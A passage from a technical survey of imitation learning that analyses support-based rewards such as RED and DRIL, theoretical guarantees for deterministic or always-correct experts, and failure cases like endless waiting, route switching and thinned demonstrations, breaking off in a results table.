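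The algorithm collects the set $D$ of all pairs in the demonstrations, then runs any reinforcement learning method on the 0-or-1 reward, with $D$ in place of the true support.

Ciosek analyses environments with finitely many states and actions, and uses long-run averages in place of discounting. The proof makes three assumptions:

- The expert is deterministic.
- The expert's sequence of states is irreducible and aperiodic. This means that it can get from any state to any other, and that its returns to a state don't follow a fixed cycle.
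- The learner's sequence of states has the same two properties.

Ciosek says that the last two assumptions could be relaxed to allow cycles. Determinism can't be relaxed, because every fixed reward has a deterministic optimal policy. Taken literally, irreducibility also requires the expert to visit every state eventually, but a driver who never leaves the road never visits the off-road states. The proof doesn't seem to rely on this requirement, because every rewarded stretch of the learner's run starts in a state that the expert visits.

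The key quantity is the expert's mixing time $\tau$. This is the number of steps after which the expert's distribution over states is within total variation distance 1/4 of its long-run distribution, whatever state it started in. If the mixing time is short, the starting state soon has little effect on which states the expert visits.

Suppose the learner leaves $D$ on a share $\kappa$ of its steps. Each departure may put it in an unusual state, but every reward of 1 after that means it is taking the expert's action. As it follows the expert, its distribution over states moves back towards the expert's. Ciosek shows that following the expert for $\ell$ steps from any starting point earns an average true reward within $4\tau/\ell$ of the expert's. Each departure therefore costs at most $4\tau$ in addition to the step itself, whatever the length of the stretch that follows. For true rewards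 between 0 and 1, the average loss per step is at most

$$(1+4\tau)\,\kappa.$$

The factor $1+4\tau$ replaces $1/(1-\gamma)$ in the coupling bound. With $\kappa = 0.001$, the loss is at most 0.041 if the expert's mixing time $\tau$ is 10 steps and 0.401 if it is 100. In the junction example, a wrong turn would cause little loss if the side road soon rejoined the motorway.

The remaining step is to show that $\kappa$ is small. The expert would earn a reward of 1 except when it visits a pair missing from $D$, which becomes rare as the data grow. A learner that maximises the reward earns at least as much as the expert. Incomplete data also can't cause the learner to mistake which action is right, because every pair in $D$ contains the expert's only action for that state.

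These steps lead to the main result. Let $|S|$ be the number of states, and suppose the demonstrations form a single run of $N$ steps, where

$$N \ge \max\left\{800\,|S|,\; 450\log\frac{2}{p}\right\}\frac{\tau^3}{\eta^2}.$$

With probability at least $1-p$, the learner's distribution over pairs is then within total variation distance $\eta$ of the expert's, and its average reward is at most $\eta$ below the expert's for every reward function with values between 0 and 1. These two guarantees are equivalent because the indicator of any event is such a reward function.

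The result requires far too many demonstrated steps to be practical. With 100 states, a mixing time of 10 steps, $\eta = 0.1$ and $p = 0.05$, it requires eight billion. Doubling the mixing time multiplies this by eight, and Ciosek warns that the bounds can be very loose for an expert that mixes slowly.

Much of this is probably due to the method of proof, which bounds the share of the expert's time spent on undemonstrated pairs by the distance between the recorded and true frequencies. That distance shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$, but the learner only needs each pair to appear once, however inaccurate the recorded frequencies are. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) found in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* that the error of cloning a deterministic expert from $N$ independent episodes falls in proportion to $|S|/N$, which is much faster.

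The result still shows that, in principle, a fixed reward leads to the same policy that GAIL is meant to find, without a classifier, if the expert is deterministic and there is enough data. However, *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) reports that cloning and some forms of adversarial imitation also need fewer demonstrations when the expert is deterministic.

### Continuous actions and the experiments

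Continuous tasks need a graded reward, as in RED. Ciosek uses

$$R'(s,a) = 1 - \min_{(s',a')\in D}\left\|(s,a)-(s',a')\right\|^2,$$

which falls with the squared distance to the nearest demonstrated pair. It needs no networks and adds no settings to tune.

The guarantee doesn't hold for this version. A learner that always stays 0.1 away from the demonstrations earns 0.99 per step under the new reward but nothing under the original. A high score therefore no longer means that the learner agrees with the expert.

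Ciosek tested the graded reward on four simulated robots (Hopper, Ant, Walker and HalfCheetah). The comparison included cloning, GAIL, GMMIL and SQIL, which gives a reward of 1 to demonstrated pairs and 0 to the learner's own. All methods except cloning used the same reinforcement learning algorithm and 500,000 steps of practice. Each experiment had five random starts, and the demonstrations ranged from part of one episode to 16 episodes.

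With 16 episodes, every method except cloning did well. With less data, the fixed reward was competitive with the best alternative on all four robots, and on Ant it reached top performance with fewer demonstrations than any other method. GMMIL needed more data than the other methods on Hopper and Walker.

Ciosek also compared the graded reward with the true reward on Hopper during the first 50,000 steps of training. The relationship was close to linear, so the graded reward was a good guide to performance even without the guarantee. The test covers only one robot and the early part of training.

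The fixed reward was also cheaper. The table gives the time each method took to train on Hopper with 16 episodes.

| Method | Training time |
|---|---|
| Cloning | 17 seconds |
| SQIL | 95 minutes |
| Fixed reward | 99 minutes |
| GAIL | 214 minutes |
| GMMIL | 449 minutes |

GAIL's time depends on how much its classifier trains. In this test, the classifier trained on 500 batches after every 32 steps of practice, and training it less would have narrowed the gap.

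### When every demonstrated action is acceptable

Many experts vary their actions, but the variation often doesn't matter. A mathematics problem can have millions of valid written solutions, and a student needs only one. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of task in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*.

Joshi and colleagues study a setting in which the learner receives a question $x$ and gives an answer $y$, which earns an unknown reward $r_\star(x,y)$ between 0 and 1. There is only one step, so the answer doesn't affect later questions. The learner trains on $m$ questions, each with one answer from a demonstrator, and never sees any rewards. Its goal is to earn almost as much as the demonstrator on new questions. Joshi and colleagues argue that supervised fine-tuning, in which a language model trains on example answers to prompts, is a problem of this kind.

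If the demonstrator only gives answers with the highest possible reward, staying on its support is enough. An answer on the support earns the maximum for its question, and any other answer earns at most 1 less. A learner that stays on the support with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ therefore earns an average reward within $\epsilon$ of the best possible. This bound doesn't depend on how often the demonstrator gives each answer, so the learner can give the demonstrator's rarest answer every time.

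The argument extends to longer tasks if we define acceptable actions by their long-term results. Suppose every action the expert might take leads to the best achievable discounted return if the learner acts optimally afterwards. Then a learner that stays on the support is optimal. Each step off the support reduces the return by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, the largest possible return from that point. Since the discounted number of such steps is $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, the total loss is at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)^2$. This is the same bound as with a deterministic expert, but here the learner's distribution can be very different from the expert's.

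Actions that look harmless one at a time may not meet this condition. For example, an expert driver might sometimes wait a moment before pulling out of a junction. Waiting is then on the expert's support, so a learner that always waits earns the full support reward without ever leaving the junction. Each wait is slightly suboptimal because it delays all later rewards by a step, and these small losses add up when the learner keeps waiting.

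A task that is impossible when the learner must match the demonstrator's answer frequencies can become easy when it only has to answer correctly. Joshi and colleagues give the extreme example of infinitely many questions to which every answer is correct. The learner can answer correctly without any demonstrations. But no number of demonstrations is always enough to learn how often the demonstrator gives each answer, because its frequencies on one question may be unrelated to those on another.

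### Why maximum likelihood can fail

In practice the learner doesn't know the support, and most test questions won't appear in its training data. It needs an assumption that links new questions to old ones, usually that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a known, limited class. Maximum likelihood, the principle behind behavioural cloning with a logarithmic loss, picks the policy in this class that gives the demonstrations the highest probability. This works well if the class contains the demonstrator's policy and isn't too large.

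Joshi and colleagues instead assume that the rule for judging answers belongs to a known class $\mathcal{R}$, and they let the demonstrator choose among correct answers in any way. If the demonstrator is always correct, this assumption is weaker than assuming that the demonstrator belongs to a known small class. Each demonstrator has a rule that accepts exactly the answers on its support, so a small class of demonstrators yields a class of rules that is no larger. The reverse isn't true, because a demonstrator can choose between two accepted answers with infinitely many different probabilities.

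Under the weaker assumption, maximum likelihood can fail. Suppose the possible answers are 0 and 1, and there are two possible rules, a strict one that accepts only 0 and a lenient one that accepts both. If the strict rule is the true one, the demonstrator always answers 0. The lenient rule permits a policy that answers 0 to every question in the training data and 1 to every other question, and this policy achieves the highest possible likelihood. If most test questions are new, it gets most of them wrong. A policy that answers 0 everywhere has the same likelihood, so maximizing likelihood could select either one.

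Allowing only one policy per rule, the one that picks uniformly among the answers the rule accepts, does not always prevent this. Suppose there is one question with 20 possible answers. The true rule accepts 11 of them and a false rule accepts 10, with only one answer, $a$, in common. If the demonstrator always gives $a$, each demonstration has probability 1/11 under the true rule's policy and 1/10 under the false rule's. Maximum likelihood therefore picks the false rule however many demonstrations there are, and the resulting policy is right only one time in ten, while repeating $a$ would always be right.

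### Learning by weighted vote

Joshi and colleagues replace maximum likelihood with a weighted vote among the rules in $\mathcal{R}$. Every rule starts with a weight of 1. For each training question, the learner picks the answer whose accepting rules have the greatest total weight. It then sees the demonstrator's answer and updates the weights.

| Demonstrated answer | Learner's answer | Rule's new weight |
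|---|---|---|
| Rule rejects it | Either | 0 |
| Rule accepts it | Rule accepts it | Unchanged |
| Rule accepts it | Rule rejects it | Doubled |

This solves both examples above from the first question onwards. Both rules support the answers 0 and $a$, while every other answer has the support of only one.

Nobody tells the learner whether its own answer was right, but the number of mistakes is still limited. The doubling adds the weight of rules that accept only the demonstrated answer. At the same time, the learner discards all rules that accept only its own answer. The learner's answer had the most weight behind it, so the discarded weight is at least as large as the added weight, and the total never rises above its starting value of $|\mathcal{R}|$, the number of rules. The true rule always accepts the demonstrated answer, so it never drops to 0, and its weight doubles whenever the learner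 makes a mistake. After $M$ mistakes its weight is $2^M$, which can't exceed the total. Therefore

$$M \le \log_2 |\mathcal{R}|.$$

With 1,000 rules, the learner makes at most nine mistakes, however many questions it answers. For some classes of this size, a simple majority vote that discards rejected rules but never doubles the weight of the others can make at least 499 mistakes, because each mistake may eliminate only one rule.

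To answer new questions, the learner picks one of its $m$ intermediate sets of weights at random and uses that. For a version with gentler updates, Joshi and colleagues prove that if every demonstration is optimal, the average reward is below the best possible by at most

$$\frac{16\log|\mathcal{R}| + 12\log(2/p)}{m}$$

with probability at least $1-p$. With 1,000 rules and $p = 0.05$, about 1,550 demonstrations guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.1. The number of possible answers doesn't matter, and neither does the number of correct ones.

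The method is so far only theoretical. A direct implementation has to store a weight for every rule, and if the rules are neural networks, the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of parameters. The weights also depend on the learner's own answers, so the method isn't a support reward in the sense of RED. This dependence makes it similar to adversarial imitation, but it aims to earn the demonstrator's reward rather than match the demonstrator's frequencies.

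### What the demonstrations cannot confirm

The guarantee for correct demonstrations depends on the expert never doing anything unacceptable, and we can't verify this from the demonstrations. In the earlier example with one state and four actions, the expert took A 90 times, B 9 times and C once. The expert may regard all three as equally good, or C may have been a slip. The data would be the same in both cases, because they include only the actions taken and not whether each was acceptable. C's rarity is a reason for suspicion only if we assume that experts seldom make mistakes, and a rare action may just as well be the right response to a rare need.

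The data can sometimes contradict the assumption. If every rule in $\mathcal{R}$ rejects at least one demonstration, all the weights fall to zero, which means either the demonstrator made a mistake or the class doesn't contain the true rule. But a large class will usually contain some rule that accepts everything in the data, whether or not the answers were good. Determinism is easier to check, since two different actions in the same recorded state disprove it. With continuous states, though, exact repeats are too rare for this check to be much use.

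Learning can take many more demonstrations if the demonstrator does not always act acceptably. Joshi and colleagues extend their method to imperfect demonstrators, but the user must supply an upper limit on how far the demonstrator falls short of the best possible reward. A limit of 1 is always safe, but in the example with 1,000 rules, it raises the number of demonstrations needed to guarantee coming within 0.1 of the demonstrator from 1,550 to about 189,000.

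Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, proved that some of these extra demonstrations are unavoidable. For a target accuracy of $\epsilon$, a learner that gives a single answer may need on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ demonstrations from an imperfect demonstrator, compared with $1/\epsilon$ from a perfect one. Their example has one question with two possible answers, only one of which is correct. The demonstrator gives the correct answer slightly more than half the time, say 52%. Both answers are in the support whichever is correct, so knowing the support doesn't help. The learner has to find out which answer is more frequent, and for $\epsilon = 0.01$ this takes on the order of 10,000 demonstrations.

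If the learner may give two answers and someone else picks the better one, it can offer both $a$ and $b$ without knowing which is more frequent. Covering the support is then enough again. Chakraborty and Ma show that the sample requirement in this setting falls back to the order of $1/\epsilon$, even for imperfect demonstrators.

Otherwise, checking acceptability requires a different kind of information. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) compares three kinds of feedback: the learner sees all the correct answers to a question, finds out whether its own answer was correct, or sees a single demonstrated answer. Only the last kind requires the assumption that the demonstrated answer is correct. With either of the other two, the learner could discover that C was a mistake.

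## What goes wrong when the expert does not always act the same way?

If an expert varies its actions and some are better than others, a learner can earn the full support reward and still perform badly. It may repeat the expert's mistakes, or combine sensible actions in a way that never finishes the task. If the expert occasionally takes every action, the support includes them all, so the ideal support reward is the same for good and bad actions.

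### A rare mistake earns full reward

Brantley and colleagues describe a task with four states in a row, $s_0$ to $s_3$. The learner starts in $s_1$ and earns a reward only in $s_3$, so it should always move forward. The demonstrator does this too, except that in $s_2$ it takes the wrong action one time in ten.

Suppose the wrong action leads back to $s_1$. The demonstrator then needs 2.2 steps on average to reach $s_3$, compared with 2 for a perfect policy. But a learner that always takes the wrong action in $s_2$ goes back and forth between $s_1$ and $s_2$ forever. Once both actions are in the data, RED gives both the best possible score, so it does not penalize this learner.

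Disagreement among clones doesn't solve the problem. With only two actions, each clone's action probabilities sum to one, so the variance across clones is the same for both actions. If $s_2$ appears $n$ times in the demonstrations, that variance is about $0.09/n$. Brantley and colleagues use this example to explain why DRIL needs its cloning updates, which teach the learner to take the wrong action only about one time in ten. Both rewards still discourage entering $s_0$, which never appears in the demonstrations.

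### What each kind of closeness guarantees

A small total variation distance rules out this failure. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a demonstrator that stays in $s_3$ once it arrives spends 98% of its discounted time there. The learner spends none, so the distance between their distributions is at least 0.98.

The earlier example with one state and four actions showed that staying on the support puts no such limit on the distance. Matching the expert's support exactly doesn't limit it either. If the expert picks A with probability 0.999 and B with probability 0.001, and the learner does the reverse, the distance is 0.998. If A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0, the average reward falls from 0.999 to 0.001.

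Foster and colleagues compare policies by their distributions over whole runs, which gives guarantees about sequences of actions as well as single steps. The table compares two criteria, closeness within $\epsilon$ in total variation distance and shared support.

| What is close | Probability of an event | Expected reward | Pairs the expert never visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributions over whole runs | Any event in a run changes by at most $\epsilon$ | A total between 0 and $R$ changes by at most $R\epsilon$ | Occur in at most $\epsilon$ of runs |
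| Occupancy measures | The share of time in any set of pairs changes by at most $\epsilon$ | An average between 0 and 1 changes by at most $\epsilon$ | Take up at most $\epsilon$ of the time |
| Supports only | Can change from almost 0 to almost 1 | Can fall from almost the maximum to almost 0 | Never occur |

The last column shows an advantage of staying on the support. If one wrong step could be disastrous, a learner that never leaves the support is safer than one that matches the expert's frequencies 99% of the time. But this protection applies only to single state-action pairs, and a long series of individually harmless steps can still lead to failure.

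### Waiting forever

Suppose a robot is waiting to deliver a parcel. At each step, the expert either waits or delivers, with probability 0.5 each. Delivery is worth 1 and nothing else earns a reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the expert's value $V$ satisfies

$$V = 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9\,V, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V = \frac{0.5}{1-0.45} \approx 0.91.$$

A learner that waits forever earns a task reward of 0. But waiting is on the support, as are delivering and everything the expert does afterwards. The learner and the expert therefore both earn a support reward of 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 10 each.

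More generally, a learner that waits with probability $w$ has a true value of $(1-w)/(1-0.9w)$.

| Probability of waiting | True value | Total support reward | Distance from expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 (the expert) | 0.91 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 10 | 0.38 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0.91 |

The support reward doesn't distinguish the best policy in the table from the worst. In practice, small errors in the estimated reward would determine which one scores higher. For example, if the estimated reward per step were 0.99 for waiting and 0.98 for everything else, waiting forever would earn 9.9 and delivering at once would earn 9.8.

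Small losses add up, as they do for the driver who keeps waiting at a junction. A robot that waits once and then behaves like the expert has a value of $0.9 \times 0.91 = 0.82$, only 0.09 below the expert's average. If the robot waits forever, its discounted losses total $10 \times 0.09$, the expert's entire value.

The expert waits half the time, but it waits ten times in a row in only about one run in 1,000. A learner whose distribution over whole runs is within 0.1 of the expert's can therefore wait ten times in a row in at most about 10% of runs.

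Recording how long the robot has waited would help only if the demonstrations were limited, because the expert's true support includes waits of every length. Of 100 demonstrated runs, fewer than one on average would contain seven or more waits, so much longer waits would look unfamiliar.

### Switching between routes

A learner can also fail by combining parts of different demonstrations. Suppose a robot has to visit shops X and Y, in either order, before going home. The robot visits X first in half the demonstrations and Y first in the other half. The recorded state contains only the robot's location.

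From X, the expert sometimes goes to Y and sometimes goes home. From Y, it sometimes goes to X and sometimes goes home. A learner can therefore go from X to Y on one route, return to X on the other, and repeat this loop forever. Each step of the loop appears in the demonstrations, so the learner earns the full support reward without ever getting home.

Matching the expert's frequencies prevents the endless loop, but the learner can still miss a shop. From each shop, it goes to the other shop half the time and home half the time. On average, it makes each trip as often per run as the expert does, but half its runs miss a shop because the recorded state leaves out where it has already been, which the expert's choice depends on. If the state included the shops already visited, only the first choice would vary, and staying on the support would be enough to visit both shops and go home.

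Route switching also occurs in cloned policies. *ElevateHead* (Yang, 2026) studies policies that choose between several demonstrated ways of doing a task. Many such policies choose again each time they plan, so they can start round one side of an obstacle and then switch to the other. Its method groups the demonstrations by how they do the task, chooses one group when the policy reaches a decision point, and keeps that choice for the rest of the episode.

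An early version often failed to commit to a route when the starting positions varied widely. In a simple obstacle task, it committed in 22% of episodes, switched routes an average of 1.38 times per episode, and succeeded 74% of the time. After Yang changed the rule for committing, it committed in 81% of episodes, switched 0.35 times per episode, and succeeded 91% of the time. Yang chose the new rule using this same task, so the benefit may be smaller on other tasks.

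A test on a new task also suggests that changing plans hurts performance. In a simulated kitchen, a robot arm had to complete four subtasks, which appeared in many different orders in the demonstrations. The final version completed all four in 45% of episodes, compared with 29% for Behavior Transformer (BeT), the best existing method Yang tested. The previous version used the same trained networks but completed all four in only 23% of episodes. Yang attributes its poor results to choosing a plan again whenever the arm seemed to have stalled, which happened about four times per episode.

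These experiments used cloning without a support reward. They show that switching between routes can hurt a policy even when cloning trains it on the expert's action frequencies. A support reward protects less against this because it does not penalize switching at a state the routes share.

### When the support covers everything

Some experts take every available action with at least a small probability. Such an expert can reach any state the learner can reach from the same start. Every state-action pair in every possible run is then in the expert's support, so the ideal support reward is always 1.

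This is common with continuous actions, because a Gaussian policy gives every action some probability density. Researchers can avoid the problem by removing the expert's randomness. Foster and colleagues, for instance, always used the average action of their Gaussian expert in their test with a simulated walking robot.

With limited data, the estimated support can still be informative, but it may become less so as the data grow. For example, suppose that in each state the expert takes the best of four actions 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. A simple program gives a reward of 1 to every state-action pair in the demonstrations and 0 to all others.

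After 10 visits to a state, there is a 74% chance that the data contain only the best action, in which case the reward identifies it. After 500 visits, there is a 98% chance that all four actions have appeared, and the reward is then the same for all of them. The recorded frequencies are more useful by then, because they show that the expert takes the best action about 97% of the time.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem but reply that, with unlimited data, behavioural cloning should be able to imitate the expert anyway, so a reward would be unnecessary.

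### Would cloning work instead?

Theory supports this reply if the cloning method can represent the expert. Foster and colleagues considered cloning with the logarithmic loss, where the learner chooses from a finite class of policies $\Pi$ that includes the expert's. With probability at least $1-\delta$, after $n$ demonstrated runs,

$$D_H^2 \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $D_H^2$ is the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's and the expert's distributions over whole runs. The total variation distance between them is at most $D_H$. With 1,000 policies and $\delta = 0.05$, it is at most 0.14 after 1,000 runs and 0.045 after 10,000. It approaches zero as the number of runs grows, however random the expert is.

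If half the demonstrations steer left round an obstacle and half steer right, behavioral cloning with a squared error learns the average action, which is to drive straight at the obstacle. Even unlimited data can't correct this, because the loss is unsuitable and more demonstrations only make the average more precise.

Yang tested a similar failure in the obstacle task. One policy minimised the absolute error of a single predicted action, which can also produce a compromise between the two ways. Five other policies each sampled one way. With two demonstrated ways, the sampling policies succeeded 72 percentage points more often on average than the single-action policy (uncertainty interval 32 to 93 points). The gap almost disappeared when there was only one way, or when the average of the two ways also reached the goal.

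Having several valid ways to act doesn't always cause this much trouble. Yang could not predict the gap on other tasks from how varied their demonstrations were. In another obstacle task, policies that predicted an average action went from never succeeding to always succeeding when they planned every two steps instead of every ten.

The amount of data matters too. With a deterministic expert, Foster and colleagues' bound on the loss of reward shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. With a random expert, the main term is proportional to

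$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\sigma^2$ measures how much the expert's random choices affect its expected future reward. When these choices matter, halving the error takes about four times as much data. Foster and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this slower rate in general, even if it can ask the expert for more labels.

If $\sigma^2 = 0$, all the expert's choices in a given state are equally good, and cloning learns at the faster rate. A learner that stays on the support then also does as well as the expert, because none of its choices changes the expected total reward. Cloning is therefore slower in the same situations where the support reward can fail.

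Rajaraman and colleagues had earlier found a rate close to $1/N$ for $N$ demonstrated runs, even with a random expert. Their learner uses the recorded action frequencies in states it has seen and picks uniformly among all actions elsewhere. With $|S|$ states and runs of $H$ steps, its expected shortfall is at most of order

$$\frac{|S|H^2\log N}{N}.$$

The faster rate doesn't contradict the slower one, because it is an average over all the datasets the learner might receive. Suppose an expert takes the only good action half the time. In 100 examples, the recorded frequency of that action will typically be about 5 percentage points too high or too low. Some learners will therefore do better than the expert and others worse. These differences cancel out on average, but any particular learner can still fall noticeably short. Foster and colleagues think the faster average rate is specific to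 problems with a small, finite number of states.

Copying an expert's random choices can also be much harder than doing the task. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step problem in which the expert's first action follows a very complicated random pattern. Cloning needs many demonstrations to learn this pattern. A learner that can ask the expert for labels needs far fewer, because it can ignore the pattern and learn to correct its mistake at the second step.

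Wang and colleagues' reply therefore holds given unlimited data, a suitable loss and a policy class that includes the expert. It doesn't show that cloning becomes reliable before the support reward becomes uninformative. In the example with four actions, cloning works well with 500 visits per state. But with continuous states, the learner may never see the same state twice, and support rewards are most attractive when demonstrations are scarce.

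### Ambiguity is not lack of data

An ensemble of clones can be misleading when there are several valid ways to act. The clones may disagree because the demonstrations differ, but DRIL assumes they disagree because they lack data. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and shrinks with more relevant demonstrations, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness or ambiguity in the data, such as several valid ways of doing a task. More data doesn't remove aleatoric uncertainty.

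*Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (2025) gives the example of a motion towards a target. If an ensemble's predictions vary widely early in the motion, there may be many ways to complete the task, or the ensemble may not have learned what to do. The paper calls distinguishing these cases a well-known problem and treats it as out of scope.

The effect on an ensemble depends on what the clones learn to predict. At a fork with an obstacle straight ahead, for example, half the demonstrations might steer fully left ($-1$) and half fully right ($+1$).

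If left and right are discrete actions and the clones use the logarithmic loss, every clone gives each action a probability of about one half. The variance across clones is about $0.25/n$ after $n$ visits, or 0.0025 after 100. A state with only five visits could have even lower variance if the expert always did the same thing there, and the ensemble would then rate that less familiar state as safer.

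If the clones minimise a squared error and can't tell the left and right demonstrations apart, they all predict a steering value close to 0. After 100 visits, their predictions differ by only about 0.1. They all steer straight at the obstacle, which no expert did. Because their disagreement is low, DRIL does not flag this action, and its cloning updates train the learner to predict the same average.

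Clones may instead memorise individual demonstrations. When every demonstration starts from a slightly different state, a flexible network can learn a separate answer for each. Yang found signs of this in a task where a robot had to align an object. The network predicted one choice with near certainty, although guessing the demonstrator's choice from similar layouts was right only 52% of the time, barely better than the 50% from always guessing the more common choice.

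Clones trained on different resamples could then choose different sides at the same fork. If three steer right and two steer left, the variance is 0.96. DRIL's score for continuous actions multiplies this by the square of the learner's steering value:

| Learner's steering | Did the expert do this? | Disagreement score | Reward with a threshold of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-1$ (left) | Yes | 0.96 | $-1$ |
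| 0 (straight ahead) | No | 0 | $+1$ |
| $+1$ (right) | Yes | 0.96 | $-1$ |

The reward penalises both demonstrated actions and favours hitting the obstacle. This can happen in DRIL if such forks make up less than 2% of the data, because DRIL sets its threshold at the 98th percentile of the expert's own scores. If forks are more common, the threshold rises to include them, and smaller disagreements caused by a lack of data no longer trigger a penalty.

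Petrazzini and Antonelo trained their clones for 2,000 passes through the data, without early stopping, so that the clones would fit the demonstrations closely but extrapolate differently from one another. Those differences help detect unfamiliar states, but such long training could also encourage memorisation at a fork.

### Measuring familiarity without predicting actions

Leaving the expert's actions out of the score is one way to separate ambiguity from lack of data. Keller and colleagues do this for robot policies that take camera images and written instructions as input. They convert each observation into a vector using the policy's own network, then measure how well the training observations cover it. Their formula is the kernel estimate that De Vito and colleagues used for support estimation, except for how it scales $\lambda$, a small number that limits the effect of noise.

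If an observation occurs $n$ times and no other observation in the data is similar to it, its score is $\lambda/(n+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0.001$ and 100 occurrences, the score is about 0.00001, whether the expert always turned left or turned each way half the time.

Ensembles can also fail to detect a lack of data, because their members often learn similar functions and so may agree in unfamiliar states. Keller and colleagues compared their score with a two-policy ensemble on ten simulated household tasks. The score performed about as well as the ensemble at ranking tasks by success rate, choosing new demonstrations and deciding when to hand over to a stronger policy, and it was up to about 50 times faster to compute.

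They caution that these tests mainly measure whether a score can identify tasks with poor coverage. Random variation between attempts made it hard to tell whether the score also identified difficult situations within a task.

Keller and colleagues used their score to request help or data, not to reward a learner. If it were used as a reward, it would not depend on the learner's action, so a car at the fork could drive straight ahead without penalty until it reached an unfamiliar state.

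RED scores the state and action together, so its estimated support can include left and right but exclude the actions between them. How well this works depends on how broadly the score generalises. Suppose we apply the kernel formula to two demonstrated actions, $-1$ and $+1$, in the same state, with a Gaussian kernel and a negligible $\lambda$. Both actions score 0, on a scale where 1 means completely unfamiliar. Driving straight ahead scores 0.96 with a kernel width of 0.5, 0.35 with a width of 1, and 0.03 with a width of 2. At a width of 2, hitting the obstacle therefore looks almost as familiar as avoiding it.

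## What goes wrong when demonstrations are few or narrow?

RED and DRIL estimate the expert's support from a sample of demonstrations. If the estimate is too tight, it excludes correct behaviour that the expert happened not to demonstrate, and the learner gets almost no reward for most of what it tries. If the estimate is too loose, it includes near-misses, such as standing still in a pose that the expert only passed through. With few demonstrations, correcting one error tends to make the other worse.

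Demonstrations can also be plentiful but narrow. A thousand recordings of a car in the middle lane contain no information about the other lanes, so the support estimate stays too tight in those lanes no matter how many similar recordings we add.

### A gait with missing steps

Suppose a robot walks along a path in the space of state-action pairs, moving 0.05 units per time step, and the RED error equals the squared distance to the nearest demonstrated pair. A real predictor behaves only roughly like this. With a full recording, a learner that walks correctly stays within 0.025 units of a demonstrated pair. Researchers often keep only one in 20 recorded steps to make the task harder. The demonstrated pairs are then 1 unit apart, and a learner that walks correctly can be 0.5 units from the nearest one. A robot that stands still in a demonstrated pose is always 0.2 units away, because its pose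 matches but its action doesn't, so standing still can have a lower error than walking correctly.

The table gives the average reward per step, $\exp(-\sigma L)$, for three values of $\sigma$.

| $\sigma$ | Walking, full recording | Walking, thinned recording | Standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

With the full recording, walking always earns more reward than standing still. With the thinned recording, standing still earns more at $\sigma = 1$ and $\sigma = 10$, so the estimate is too loose. At $\sigma = 100$ walking earns more again, but about 70% of correct steps earn less than 0.1. A learner that is still falling over earns almost no reward, so it gets little indication of how to improve.

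All three values satisfy Wang and colleagues' rule for choosing $\sigma$, because the error on the demonstrated pairs is zero. *Noise-Guided Transport* (Blondé, Candido Ramos and Kalousis, 2025) reports that RED's original experiments hard-coded a different value for every task, ranging from 250 to 250,000. Differences in the scale of the errors probably explain some of that range. Even so, someone with no true reward to tune against has little basis for choosing $\sigma$.

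Blondé and colleagues avoid $\sigma$ by dividing the rewards in each training batch by the gap between their 5th and 95th percentiles. This spreads out rewards clustered near zero but keeps their order, so if standing still gets a higher reward than most correct steps before the rescaling, it still does afterwards.

### The quantile in DRIL

DRIL's threshold involves the same trade-off. Suppose the clones' disagreement is below 0.01 on 90% of the demonstrated pairs, below 0.02 on 98% of them, and never above 0.05. At a bend missing from the demonstrations, the correct action has a disagreement of 0.015, and an action that leads off the road has 0.03. A threshold at the 90th percentile penalises both actions, and a threshold at the maximum rewards both. A threshold at the 98th percentile rewards the correct action and penalises the other, but only because their disagreements happen to fall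 on either side of 0.02.

With few demonstrations, the threshold itself becomes unreliable. Among 4,000 demonstrated pairs, 80 lie above the 98th percentile, but among 50 only one does, so one or two unusual pairs can determine the threshold. The clones have also trained on most of the pairs used to set it, so they probably agree more on those pairs than on new ones from the same expert, which tends to make the estimated support too narrow.

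### How fast the estimate improves

Theory gives a rate for the kernel version of RED. Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2020), in *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning*, the follow-up to their paper on RED, write the typical guarantee for a single state-action pair. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error of the estimate after $n$ expert pairs is at most

$$\frac{c\,\log(1/\delta)}{n^{\alpha}}.$$

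Citing De Vito and colleagues and later work, they give $\alpha = 1/2$ and report that no estimator can converge faster without further assumptions. Halving the bound therefore takes four times as many demonstrated pairs. If $c$ were 1 and $\delta$ were 0.05, the bound would be 0.05 with 4,000 pairs, 0.21 with 200 and 0.42 with 50. With eight pairs it would exceed 1, which guarantees nothing for a score between 0 and 1. The real value of $c$ depends on the task and is usually unknown, so the rate isn't enough to work out how many demonstrations are needed.

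The rate requires regularity conditions on the distribution, in addition to the separating kernel and independent samples that the kernel method needed. Thinning removes 95% of the pairs but probably less than 95% of the information, because consecutive steps are similar. Narrow demonstrations violate the assumptions more seriously, because they don't sample the expert's whole distribution. The rate also doesn't apply to RED's neural networks.

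### RED on thinned demonstrations

Wang and colleagues tested RED on six simulated robot tasks, using demonstrations from policies trained by reinforcement learning. Each task had four trajectories of 1,000 steps, except Humanoid, which had 80 trajectories. They kept only every 20th step because cloning competes with adversarial methods when it has full trajectories. This left 4,000 state-action pairs for Humanoid and 200 for each of the other tasks.

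| Task | Expert | Cloning | RED | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3777.8 | 312.3 | 1056.5 | 3826.5 |
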